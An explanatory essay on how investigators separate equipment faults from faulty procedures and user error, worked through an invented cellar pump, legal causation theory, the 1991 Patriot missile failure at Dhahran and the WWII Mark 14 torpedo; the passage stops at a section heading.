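# Dividing responsibility for a failure between equipment and the way it is used

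## What an investigator has to separate

After the Battle of Jutland in 1916, in which three British battlecruisers blew up, Vice Admiral Sir David Beatty told an officer that something was wrong with the ships. In the officer's account, which opens Lambert's *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?* (1998), Beatty added that something was wrong with the system too.

Anyone who investigates the failure of a technical system has to determine whether the machine was bad, people used it badly, or, as is quite often the case, both. Accident boards, courts and military test teams have long done this work, and people who study failures of AI systems have recently taken it up. Dividing responsibility wrongly leads to the wrong remedy. If the machine was at fault and the owner only retrains the staff, it will eventually fail again, and a redesign does little if users go on abusing the machine.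 The parties are also seldom neutral, since makers tend to blame the way the machine was used and users tend to blame the machine.

### Equipment, doctrine and execution

An invented example will help define the terms. A factory keeps its cellar dry with an electric pump. The pump heats up as it runs, and its maker designed it to work at casing temperatures up to 80°C. A dial on the casing shows the temperature, and a switch beside it stops the motor. Under the factory's written procedure, the operator on shift must read the dial every half hour, stop the pump at 80°C and restart it when it has cooled. The cellar can go an hour without pumping. If the pump seizes, the cellar floods by morning.

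The *equipment* is the thing as built and delivered, including the motor, the casing, controls such as the dial and switch, and any software, such as a program that sets the motor's speed. *Doctrine* means the procedures, settings, limits, training and accepted habits that govern how people use the equipment. *Execution* is what the users did on the occasion, whether or not it followed doctrine. The *operating limits* are the conditions the maker designed the equipment to work in, which for this pump means a casing no hotter than 80°C.

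The 80°C figure is both the maker's operating limit and a line in the factory's procedure, but only because the factory copied it. An investigator who finds "the limit" in a document needs to know whose limit it is. Similarly, a setting such as the pump's speed is part of the equipment when it leaves the maker's works, but becomes doctrine once the factory changes it. Accepted habits also count as doctrine, even if no manual contains them. According to the summary in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, Lambert's own explanation of the Jutland explosions was such a habit, the stacking of bags of cordite (the guns' propellant) inside the turrets to fire faster.

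### Four ways for the pump to fail

In the simplest case, the casing is at 60°C, the operator has followed the procedure fully, and the pump seizes because a bearing cracked. The equipment failed within its operating limits, so the failure can be explained without reference to how the factory used it.

Suppose the factory wants a drier cellar and rewrites the procedure so that operators stop the pump when it reaches 95°C. The operator follows the procedure, and the pump seizes at 90°C. The maker never promised a pump that would run at 90°C. Doctrine took the equipment outside its limits, and the operator's obedience contributed to the failure.

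Even with the procedure back at 80°C, an operator may fall asleep, miss three readings and let the casing reach 90°C. The doctrine was sound and the operator did not follow it, so the failure lies in execution. Investigators can reach this verdict too easily, because the rule is posted and somebody plainly broke it. They need to find out what happens on other nights. If most shifts skip the two o'clock reading and the foreman knows, skipping it is the factory's real doctrine, even though the posted rule requires the reading.

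A failure is harder to attribute to equipment or use when nobody could have followed the procedure. For example, a rag blocks a pump's inlet, and the casing goes from 70°C to 90°C in four minutes. The procedure requires the operator to stop the pump at 80°C, but it also has him read the dial only every half hour, and he minds five other pumps on two floors. He makes his rounds on time, but the pump seizes between readings. The maker can correctly say that the pump was outside its limits, the factory can cite the instruction to stop at 80°C, and the operator can show a complete log of readings. In other cases, the machine cannot meet the procedure's requirements. A procedure may require full speed all through August and also forbid any temperature above 80°C, when a sound pump at full speed in August reaches 85°C.

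The failure came from combining a pump that had no cut-out with readings taken only every half hour. Either party could have prevented it alone, the maker by fitting a cut-out that stopped the pump at 80°C or the factory by keeping somebody at the dial. So neither is wholly responsible, and any further division depends on what each knew about the other. A factory ought to write its procedures for the pump it has, but if the maker's manual did not say how fast a blocked pump heats up, the factory may have written the best procedure its information allowed. Similarly, a maker ought to design for the people who will use the pump, but it may never have learned that one person would mind six pumps.

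### Cause, responsibility and remedy

An investigator may have to decide what caused the failure, who should be held responsible for it, and what should be changed. People often confuse these questions, partly because the word "cause" is used in all three. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes three corresponding uses of the word. People use it to pick out the conditions that best explain a past event, to determine how far an agent is responsible for an outcome, and to predict what will happen when certain conditions come together, which they need to know to prevent a repetition.

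According to the same entry, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal liability. It is not necessary because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and owners for what a dangerous dog does. It is not sufficient because the law must also treat the conduct as unlawful or as a source of liability, and the harm must be of a kind the law is meant to remedy. For example, a burglar who cuts himself on the window he is breaking may well get no compensation, whatever caused the cut.

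In the case of the sleeping operator, the questions of cause, liability and remedy can have different answers. Suppose he works for a contractor, and the flood ruins goods that a neighbour had stored in the cellar. The operator caused the flood, in that his missing three readings best explains it. The neighbour may still have a claim against the contractor, who was at home in bed and did nothing wrong, because an employer bears that risk. The sensible change is to the pump, because some other operator will fall asleep sooner or later and a switch that cuts the motor at 80°C costs little. The pump fully met its specification, so recommending the switch does not imply that the pump was defective. The switch is worth adding even though the operator caused the flood.

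Some legal theorists would deliberately combine two of these questions by letting the remedy settle who pays. The encyclopedia credits Posner with proposing that responsibility should fall on whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply. Under that rule, the maker, the factory or the contractor would pay the neighbour's bill, depending on which could have prevented the flood at the lowest cost. Legislators and judges have mostly kept the older causal language.

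Work on AI incidents has tended to focus on remedies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on the world themselves, for instance through a browser or a bank account. It sorts the causes of incidents into system factors (choices in design and development), contextual factors (the task, tools and information the agent meets) and cognitive errors (observable flaws in how the agent takes in information, decides or acts). The paper acknowledges that the line between system and context can blur. A reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour in training, is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. The paper recommends classifying such a factor wherever it best points to a fix. This rule works well for choosing a repair but poorly for deciding who is responsible, since the easiest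 place to fix a fault may not be where it arose. The paper's categories also differ from the division into equipment and doctrine, because they treat a developer's standing instructions to the agent as a system factor, although such instructions serve much the same purpose as the notice on the factory wall.

### Three kinds of inquiry

Which question comes first depends on who is asking. A safety investigation aims to prevent future accidents. *Annex 13* (2024), the standard for air accident investigations set by the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, makes prevention their sole objective and excludes apportioning blame or liability. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires any proceedings over blame to be separate.

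The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Under the NTSB's rules (2021), it determines one or more "probable causes" and issues safety recommendations, in a fact-finding proceeding without opposing sides. Companies whose products or staff were involved may join as parties if they can supply qualified technical people, which gives investigators access to the companies' knowledge. The companies' representatives may not hold legal positions or represent claimants or insurers, and as far as practicable they should not have been directly involved in the accident. Other federal agencies may contribute but have no part in determining the probable cause.

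An inquiry of this type into the blocked inlet would probably list the rag, the half-hourly readings and the missing cut-out together, and recommend whatever would best prevent a recurrence. It would not be meant to rank these causes by blame, so a reader cannot work out the maker's and the factory's shares of the blame by counting the causes on each side.

A legal claim is narrower, because it concerns particular parties and only some descriptions of their conduct matter. In the older Stanford entry's example, it may be relevant that Smith drove at sixty miles an hour in a built-up area but not that he drove a Mercedes, though both describe the same drive. If the neighbour sues the factory for negligence over the blocked inlet, he has to show that something negligent, perhaps leaving six pumps to one man, caused the flood. The rag may explain a good deal even if nobody did anything wrong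 in relation to it. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which covers English and American law and related legal systems, adds that where several causes were each necessary, courts commonly hold each wrongdoer liable for the whole harm. The injured person's own negligence can bar or reduce the claim, and this is one place where percentages of fault are used. A judgment against the factory therefore does not rule out a fault in the pump, since it may be that nobody sued the maker.

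In an acceptance test, a buyer runs the equipment before taking it over to see whether it meets the contract. A failure counts against the equipment only if it occurs under the agreed conditions. A pump that seizes at 90°C because the test crew ignored the limit has not failed the test. Whether a failure caused by the blocked inlet counts depends on the contract. If the contract requires the pump to survive a blockage, the failure counts. If it requires only steady running with a clear inlet, the pump passes, though a later blockage may still stop it and flood the cellar. A pass establishes that the maker delivered what the buyer ordered, but the test doesn't check whether the buyer ordered the right thing.

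### The but-for test and substitution

All three inquiries must distinguish causes from irrelevant factors, usually with the *but-for test*, which asks whether the failure would have happened if one factor had been different and the rest the same. *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a US Supreme Court employment discrimination case, describes the method as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The court warns that the test can identify many causes, because events often have more than one but-for cause. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal his turn, each lapse may be a but-for cause of the collision, and the test does not show which mattered more. The test also fails when either of two causes would have been enough. If two huntsmen fire at the same moment and each shot alone would have killed, removing just one shot would not have saved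 the victim, so neither counts as a cause. The older Stanford entry describes a revised test, which asks whether a factor was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. Both shots meet this test. Critics reply that it relies on dependable generalisations, which hardly exist outside inorganic physical processes. If they are right, the revised test will work better for equipment faults, such as cracked bearings, than for human ones, such as operator fatigue.

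*Substitution* tests the but-for question by changing the equipment, the procedure or the user while holding the other two fixed, to see which change alters the result. With the cracked bearing, another pump of the same model would have kept running, but another operator would have seen the same seizure. With the procedure that allowed 95°C, replacing the pump or the operator would have changed nothing, but restoring the old limit would have prevented the failure. When the operator was asleep, an alert one would have saved the pump. With the blocked inlet, a new pump of the same model or a better operator would not have helped, and only a redesigned pump or a rewritten procedure would have. A pump with an automatic cut-out would have survived three of these four nights, but that does not mean the original pump was at fault on all three. To learn whether the equipment was at fault, the investigator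 should substitute a pump that meets the specification the original was supposed to meet, though any pump that somebody could build is a fair substitute when deciding what to change.

The work then goes in this order:

1. Establish what the maker built the equipment for and what its users were told.
2. Test the equipment and the procedure separately.
3. Where nobody can repeat the failure, compare it with similar cases.
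4. Decide whether the users could have done what doctrine asked of them.
5. Classify the failure, under rules that the parties agreed beforehand if it happened in a test programme.
6. State shares last, and with particular care if the failure needed both causes.

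## Establishing what the equipment was built for and what its users were told

Before naming a cause for the flooded cellar, an investigator needs four records:

- the design specification, with the operating limits the maker set;
- the configuration, meaning the state the pump was in that night, including every change since delivery;
- the written procedure the operators had in front of them;
- the practice they had really learned, from training and from one another.

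Comparing these records often narrows the search quickly. If the pump has a cheaper bearing than the specification calls for, the investigator looks first at whoever built or repaired it. If the written procedure differs from the specification, as the factory's 95°C rule does, that suggests a problem with doctrine.

Specifications state limits, but they also rest on unwritten assumptions. The designer of a cellar pump may have assumed clean water because every cellar he had seen held it. If the manual doesn't mention water quality, a factory that pumps sandy water has broken no stated limit, even though the designer never meant the pump for sand. A written limit can also be wrong if the trials behind it didn't match the conditions of service, as with the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo. Without the specification, an investigator can describe a failure in detail but can't classify it as a defect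 or misuse, because both judgments require comparing the event with a limit.

Software makes configuration easy to lose track of, because two pumps that look identical may run different programs. If nobody noted the version, a test on a second pump proves little, since that pump may behave differently. The relevant copy of the written procedure is the one on the factory wall, with its amendments and the dates they arrived, because head office's current edition may contain a warning added after the flood. An investigator who cannot recover the procedure as issued cannot show that the operator broke a rule.

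Practice is the hardest of the four to establish because most of it is unwritten. Training notes, logs from other shifts and interviews with whoever taught the operator all help. Without them, the investigator can't tell one operator's lapse from a factory-wide habit.

### What to preserve, and how soon

The investigator should first collect the evidence that is most easily lost. Switching off a failed machine may erase its memory, and a technician may install the latest software within the hour. So the investigator should copy the logs, settings and program before anyone restarts the equipment, then set aside the failed item unrepaired, along with the manuals and bulletins that were on site. Witnesses should write down their accounts early, but instrument readings are better evidence where the two conflict.

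In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, described what investigators learned from the ship's radar tapes. Officers had misremembered whether the airliner was climbing or descending. One operator had pressed the wrong button 23 times but reported pressing the right one a few times.

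In the 1991 Gulf War the US Army used Patriot, a mobile air-defence missile system, against the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia and Israel. The Patriot project manager later claimed success against about 70% of the Scuds that had threatened defended areas. Davis (1992) testified to Congress for its auditor, the General Accounting Office, in *Operation Desert Storm* that the documents behind this claim did not support it. One engineer had surveyed damage in Saudi Arabia for 24 days in all. He had reached each site days or weeks after the impact, often after people had filled the crater and cleared the debris. His draft report counted a Scud warhead as destroyed in the air unless somebody had found damage on the ground, but some units had never looked for damage.

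The radar could have provided better evidence, but Hildreth noted that it printed a record of the track only if an officer pressed a button during the engagement. The Army had such printouts for only about a fifth of the warheads it claimed to have destroyed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a later review, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements. This is not the success rate, because for most of the other engagements nobody had collected data that could show whether the warhead was destroyed.

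### When the failed part passes its test

A similar mistake about absent evidence is common in repair workshops. A mechanic removes a part that seems to have failed, the workshop tests it, and it works. Engineers call this result "no fault found", among other names. Khan, Phillips and colleagues tried to standardise these names in *No fault found, Retest ok, Cannot duplicate or fault not found*. Ungar, who writes about electronic testing, defines the result narrowly as a unit passing its first test at the repair depot. A unit that meets this definition may still have been faulty when the mechanic removed it.

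This result is common in aviation, although the published rates at hand are old. FlightGlobal reported that a British Airways engineer told an industry meeting in September 1995 that it occurred in 38% of the electronic units the airline's workshops checked after removal for apparent defects, at a cost of £34 million a year. Thai Airways gave a rate above 50% for one type of display-system unit on its Boeing 747-400s.

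Blaming the users is the quickest way to explain a failure. Carroll (2001), in *Component No Fault Found*, complained that people in the industry generally assumed airline mechanics were wrong, and blamed them both for failing to use the aircraft's built-in test equipment and for using it. Mechanics do remove good parts, but sometimes they have sensible reasons. A Honeywell vice president told Aviation Today, in *Special Report Avoiding NFF* (2005), that some airlines send in two or three components in response to one pilot report, because the removals cost far less than delaying an aircraft. If one of two removed units caused the trouble, the other will pass its test, and the workshop will record a 50% rate of "no fault found" even though the pilot reported a real fault.

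Or the part may have a real but intermittent fault that appears only under certain conditions, such as when a cracked joint warms up and opens. It may also have a fault that occurs consistently in service but not in the workshop's test. A pump that seizes after six hours in a cellar in August may run normally for twenty minutes on a cool bench.

To choose among these readings, an investigator needs to know which machine each unit came out of every time it was removed. If one pump, identified by its serial number, keeps coming back from different cellars with the same complaint, it probably has an intermittent fault. If one cellar rejects pump after pump and each works elsewhere, the trouble is probably in the cellar's wiring or pipework. Complaints that follow a particular shift, whatever pump it uses, suggest a problem with how that shift handles or diagnoses pumps. If many pumps of one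 model fail in the same way in service but all pass on the bench, the bench test is the first thing to check.

The next step is to repeat the test at the temperature, load and running time of the actual failure, because blaming the user without that test is a guess. If the equipment passes, user error becomes more plausible, but the result doesn't show what the user did wrong. Some faults never reach the workshop because, as Ungar points out, people "repair" a hung computer by restarting it, which leaves no maintenance record. Restarting also resets the running time, and some software faults occur only after the computer has been running for a long time.

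### The battery at Dhahran

On the evening of 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a warehouse near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that American troops were using as a barracks. It killed 28 soldiers and injured about 100. According to the Department of Defense paper *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*, two Patriot batteries were in range. One was out of operation, and the other, Alpha Battery, did not track the missile and so never fired.

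Officials first blamed the Scud. At a press briefing, they cited the warehouse's location and the path of debris from a disintegrating missile, and a senior officer told reporters that the missile had tumbled, which put it outside the parameters for an attack. By May, Army investigators had concluded that the computer was at fault, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The fullest public account is GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), for which auditors interviewed project officials and checked the Army's findings against the program's instructions.

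There was no recording from the battery because Patriot had no built-in data recorder and American commanders had decided against using the portable ones available to them. They feared that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did attach recorders to the Patriots they controlled, and their data exposed the fault.

To follow a Scud, Patriot's radar first scans its whole beam. When it detects something that moves like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be when the radar next looks and processes only the radar returns from that area, which GAO calls the range gate. Finding the object there confirms that it is a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer finds nothing and drops the target. The prediction is essentially the missile's speed multiplied by the time since the last detection, so an error in the time moves the gate.

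Patriot's clock counted the time since start-up in whole tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 never terminates, just as a third never terminates in decimal, so the computer's 24-bit registers (its short-term stores for numbers) held a shortened value. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that this value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so the converted time fell behind by about 0.000000095367 seconds with each tick.

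An error of 0.000000095367 seconds per tick adds up to 0.0275 seconds after eight hours (288,000 ticks) and 0.3433 seconds after a hundred hours (3,600,000 ticks). At about 2,000 metres a second, a Scud covers 55 metres in 0.0275 seconds and 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds. The table below gives GAO's figures for the error and the shift. Its last column scales up the Israeli finding that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

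| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The shifts in the table don't match the Scud speed in GAO's text, which is 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second. That speed would make the last shift only about 575 metres. Davis's testimony gives 6,500 to 7,200 feet a second for Iraq's extended-range Scud, or roughly 1,980 to 2,190 metres a second, and the table fits the lower end of that range. Either speed puts the target well outside the gate. Project officials told GAO that Patriot would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, after about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours.

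Skeel noticed that this explanation is incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by the same proportion, the error almost disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error would misplace the Scud by about two millimetres, however long the system had been running. Skeel found that the error did not disappear because programmers adapting the old software to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate routine for converting the clock time, but had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the answer.

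If Skeel is right, an upgrade introduced the running-time problem, and the specification for the original system would not have revealed it. An investigator would need to know which version Alpha Battery was running. The number of versions is also hard to establish. GAO reported six modifications during the conflict, while Davis described a first set, finished within a week in August 1990, and two more after the Scud attacks began, neither meant to correct the clock.

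If a workshop had removed Alpha Battery's computer, switched it on and tested it for an hour, the gate would have shifted by seven metres and the computer would have passed.

### What the Army knew and what it told the crews

Patriot's designers meant it for use in Europe, against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected crews to move it often to avoid detection and to operate it for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries mostly stayed in permanent positions and operated around the clock.

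On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy, wrote a correction and released it on 16 February in a new software version. They did not use the data to work out how long a battery could run before it stopped tracking. If the shift grows in proportion to time, 20% after eight hours becomes 50% after twenty.

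On 21 February the office sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and saying that a software change was on its way. The office did not define "very long". Army officials told GAO they had presumed no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. Alpha Battery had been running for 100 hours at the time of the attack, so it must have started by about the afternoon of 21 February. By GAO's calculations, it could no longer track a Scud from around midday on the 22nd, and it stayed in operation for three more days.

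The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that draws on 1991 press reports, adds that the software cassettes reached Riyadh on the 24th and did not have the highest delivery priority.

### A software fault, or use outside the limits?

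The case for a software fault is that the computer had to predict where a missile would be and was wrong by 687 metres, though nothing had broken and no input was false. An inconsistency in the program caused the error, and the Army wrote a software fix within five days of receiving the Israeli data. That the system was originally designed for slower aircraft is a weak defence, because the Army had modified the software specifically for Scuds six months earlier and then placed the batteries where they would have to wait for them.

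The failure can also be attributed to the way the system was used. The crew ran it for more than four days, though its designers expected it to run for a few hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A restart at any time in the last 20 hours would have kept the shift below the point at which tracking failed. Four days before the attack, the project office had warned users about long runs.

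The but-for test does not choose between these accounts. With the corrected program, Alpha Battery would have tracked the Scud at 100 hours, and with a recent restart it would have done so on the old program. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, met the same difficulty within the software itself. He identified two faults, the poor conversion of the clock time and the choice to rely on time since start-up at all, and argued that putting either right would have been enough. Causal analysis alone, he concluded, gives no reason to rank one above the other, and any ranking has to come from the standards of software engineering. (Both counterfactuals also stop at tracking. Given how little evidence there is that Patriots destroyed the warheads they did engage, nobody can be confident that a working battery would have saved the barracks.)

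It helps to ask whether anyone had stated the limit that the crew supposedly exceeded, expressed it as a number, and passed it on to the people who needed it.

Only a stated limit separates proper use from improper use, because no one else can know what the designers expected. Ladkin observed that GAO never says whether Patriot's requirements contained a maximum running time. GAO reports what the designers intended and what officials presumed. The designers intended crews to move Patriot every few hours to hide it from an enemy, so even a crew that knew this would have had no reason to connect moving with the clock's accuracy.

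Users need a number because people judge vague words by their own experience. An official who believed that nobody ran a battery for eight hours may have understood "very long" as twelve hours, while a crew that had kept its system on for days without visible trouble could reasonably have taken it to mean weeks. The number also has to measure something the user can observe, such as hours since the last restart.

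Delivery means that the limit reached the people at the controls before the failure, in a form they would use. GAO states that the message went to Patriot users. It does not say whether Alpha Battery's crew read it, and the interviews it lists are with project and headquarters officials, not the crew. The fourth record, practice, therefore does not show whether the crew knew of the warning, whether anyone had taught them to restart regularly, or whether their commanders had told them to keep the radar on.

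A maker can leave a limit unstated where users can see the danger for themselves. A factory doesn't need a written warning against pumping acid through a water pump, and listing every such misuse would make the important warnings harder to find. The operators at Dhahran could not see the danger. According to Saǧlam, they were expecting the missile because a unit further forward had tracked it, but their own equipment gave them no sign of it.

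The running-time limit therefore fails the test on the number alone, whatever the missing interviews might have added. Alpha Battery's crew did not exceed any limit it is known to have been given, so an investigator could not fairly blame the failure on execution. That leaves a fault in the equipment and a gap in doctrine that the Project Office could have closed with the data it already had. If the message of 21 February had told crews to restart every eight hours and warned that tracking would fail after twenty, the program would have been just as faulty, but a crew that read the message and still ran for 100 hours would have had to explain why, perhaps by showing that it could not spare 90 seconds of radar cover.

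## Testing the equipment and the procedure separately

Only calculation supports the claim that a corrected program or a recent restart would have let Alpha Battery track the Scud, because nobody could repeat the events of that evening. Investigators who still have the equipment and the procedure can replace either one and test the result. Testing costs more than calculating, but it can also reveal faults that nobody thought to include in a calculation.

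### Four combinations

Suppose the factory's pumps have been seizing for a month. The investigator suspects the bearings, which came from a cheap supplier, and also the rule that lets the casing reach 95°C. She keeps the rule and fits a sound bearing. Then she puts the cheap bearing back and restores the 80°C limit. Finally, she changes both. Together with the original arrangement, that makes four combinations, which is why the design is called a two-by-two test. The results might look like this:

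| | Limit of 95°C | Limit of 80°C |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap bearing | Seizes | Seizes |
| Sound bearing | Seizes | Runs |

If she had only tried each change alone, she would have seen two more seizures and concluded that neither the bearing nor the rule mattered. In fact, either fault alone was enough to make the pump seize. This is *masking*, in which one fault hides another until somebody removes the first. The but-for test fails here for the same reason it fails with the two huntsmen, and only trying both changes together reveals the masking.

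Other results are easier to read. If the sound bearing runs under either limit and the cheap one under neither, the trouble is in the equipment. If the limit makes all the difference and the bearing none, it is in the procedure. With the blocked inlet, where a change on either side would have been enough, the pump seizes only in the original combination. (The same table works for an AI system, with the trained model as the equipment and its instructions and permissions as the procedure.)

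Each combination needs enough trials to reveal an occasional failure. A pump that seizes one night in twenty will probably run through a single test night without seizing, whichever bearing it has. To be 95% confident that a repaired pump fails less often than that, the investigator needs 59 nights in a row without a seizure.

### What makes a result valid

The investigator should test the equipment that users receive, because a maker's best fitter may be able to make a prototype work when the units sold do not. The equipment should carry what it carries in service and run at the same temperature, load and speed. Ordinary operators should run it, since the person who wrote the procedure may be the only one who can follow it. The investigator should also measure the outcome directly. For a pump draining a cellar, this means measuring the water that leaves the cellar, because the motor can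 run without moving any water.

The US Navy met none of these conditions properly with its Mark 14 torpedo, and it took 21 months of war to find out what was wrong.

### The case against the submarine crews

The Mark 14 was the newest torpedo that American submarines carried when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. It weighed about 3,000 pounds, cost about $10,000 and could run 4,500 yards at 46 knots. A depth gear was supposed to hold it at the depth the crew had set. Its exploder, the Mark 6, could set off the warhead when the torpedo struck a hull or when it sensed a ship's magnetic field as the torpedo passed under the keel, where warships had little protection. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for the weapon, and the Bureau's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, designed and tested it.

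Complaints began within weeks. In December 1941 the submarine Sargo fired 13 torpedoes without a hit, according to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*. According to the Navy's chief historian, Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, the Bureau first blamed the submarine captains. In late January 1942 it sent a team to Pearl Harbor under a torpedo expert, Lieutenant Commander Walker. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, quotes a staff officer who went through the inspection. Walker drilled the crews in preparing torpedoes and at one point turned a gyroscope backwards, which the officer noticed and corrected. By the officer's account, Walker pointed out no faults in the crews' procedures, but Walker's report blamed the crews for all the torpedo problems. The team did not test the torpedo itself any further.

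The Bureau was wrong, but it had some evidence for its view, which Rowland and Boyd set out in the chapter *Torpedoes* of the official history, *U.S. Navy Bureau of Ordnance in World War II*. In mid-1943 the Pacific submarine command itself reported only nine failures of the contact exploder in more than 1,800 shots, with over 600 hits. Some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes, while others in the same theatre, with the same equipment, managed less than 10%. About 40% of attacks took place at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when captains could hardly judge a target's course and speed or see what their torpedoes had done.

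Some failures probably were the crews' doing. Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, by a former commander of US submarine forces, generally attributes torpedoes that circled, leapt out of the water or refused to run to poor preparation and faulty adjustment. (Cox counts circling among the Mark 14's own defects.)

The comparison between captains varies the user and keeps the equipment roughly constant. It is good evidence that captains differed, but it can't show that the torpedo was sound. A captain who hit with 60% of his shots might have hit with 80% using a better torpedo. To find out, the Bureau had to change or measure the torpedo.

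### The trials before the war

Newport had tested the Mark 14 at length, but not with the warhead it would carry in combat. For practice shots, fitters replaced the warhead with a head full of water, which the torpedo expelled at the end of its run so that it would float and could be reused. The two heads weighed about the same for years, until the Bureau began enlarging the explosive charge, eventually from 507 to 668 pounds. After that, a torpedo that kept its depth in practice was heavier in the nose when it carried a live warhead, and ran deeper. Fleet exercises did not expose this, because crews set practice torpedoes to pass under the target ship and nobody measured how far under it they went.

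The depth gear had a separate fault, which Milford explained in a technical history for the Naval Submarine League. The gear measured depth by the water pressure at an opening in the torpedo's skin. When a torpedo is moving, the pressure at its nose is higher than that of still water at the same depth, and the pressure towards its tail is generally lower. The difference grows with the square of the speed. At 45 knots the excess at the nose equals 88 feet of seawater, so a sensor that reads low by a ninth of that is about ten feet off. The designers had moved the depth gear to the tail, where it registered too little pressure and steered the torpedo down as if it were running shallow.

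Newport checked the depth with a recorder that also worked by pressure. The recorder sat in the practice head, where the pressure was low by almost the same amount as at the torpedo's own depth sensor, so both instruments gave the same wrong depth. Testing the recorder in a tank of still water would not have revealed the error, which arises only when water flows past. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, but nets drift and sag, so the staff discounted the net result when it differed from the recorder's.

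A warning came in 1938, when half of one destroyer command's torpedoes malfunctioned in an exercise off Coronado, California. Many surfaced with mud from the bottom, 90 feet down, on their heads. The Bureau sent an officer to investigate, and he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance or rough handling than to the mud.

There was even less evidence that the magnetic exploder worked. Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes two live shots at an old submarine in 1926. One torpedo passed under the keel without exploding, and the other sank the target. With one success in two attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 99%. The Navy did not repeat the experiment before the war. A small group at Newport assembled and tested the exploders in strict seclusion, so ordinary torpedomen had no part in these trials either.

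### The net at Frenchman Bay

In October 1941 Newport had found signs that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but the Bureau did not tell the submarine commands until the following spring. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took over the submarines of the Southwest Pacific in May 1942, decided to measure the depth himself. On 20 June his men strung a large fishing net across Frenchman Bay, near Albany in Western Australia. The submarine Skipjack fired torpedoes at it from 850 yards, with practice heads that the crew had prepared to weigh the same as live ones. Invention & Technology gives these results for three shots:

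| Depth set (feet) | Depth of the hole in the net (feet) | Error (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 10 | 18 | 8 |
| 0 | 11 | 11 |

The average error was just over 11 feet. The Bureau objected that the torpedoes had been out of trim, with their weight badly distributed. The objection was fair, because a nose-heavy torpedo runs deep even when its depth gear works, and three shots were a small sample. Lockwood had the practice heads modified to correct the trim and fired again, with much the same result. After Admiral Ernest King, the Navy's commander in chief, intervened, the Bureau ran its own test. On 1 August it informed the fleet that the Mark 14 ran an average of ten feet too deep. Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes by the time of Lockwood's test.

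Crews could immediately compensate for the equipment fault by changing their procedure and setting each torpedo ten feet shallower.

### Torpedoes that exploded too soon

With the depth corrected, many more torpedoes exploded before they reached the target. The magnetic exploder reacted to how quickly the horizontal part of the magnetic field changed as the torpedo moved. A steel ship distorts the earth's field, and where that field points steeply downward, as it does at Newport, the sharpest change comes almost directly under the keel. Near the equator the earth's field is nearly horizontal and the change begins further out, so the exploder could go off 50 feet short. Newport had done most of its testing at one magnetic latitude.

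An explosion 50 feet short of a ship looks like a hit through a periscope, so combat reports could record premature explosions as hits. On the night of 9 April 1943, the submarine Tunny got between the columns of a Japanese convoy with three aircraft carriers and fired all ten of her tubes. Her crew heard seven explosions, but the torpedoes had gone off early and did only minor damage. Submariners believed that about 10% of their shots exploded prematurely. The Bureau, working from the combat reports, estimated no more than 2%.

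The Bureau proposed that torpedoes run 700 yards before arming instead of 450, and added a list of conditions for firing them. King found the longer distance unacceptable. On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarine crews to switch off the magnetic feature. Rowland and Boyd date the order to 24 July, but Cox and Milford give June. According to an account of the correspondence published by the Naval Submarine League, Nimitz told the Bureau that it was impracticable to choose the recommended conditions in combat.

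### Nine hits and no explosion

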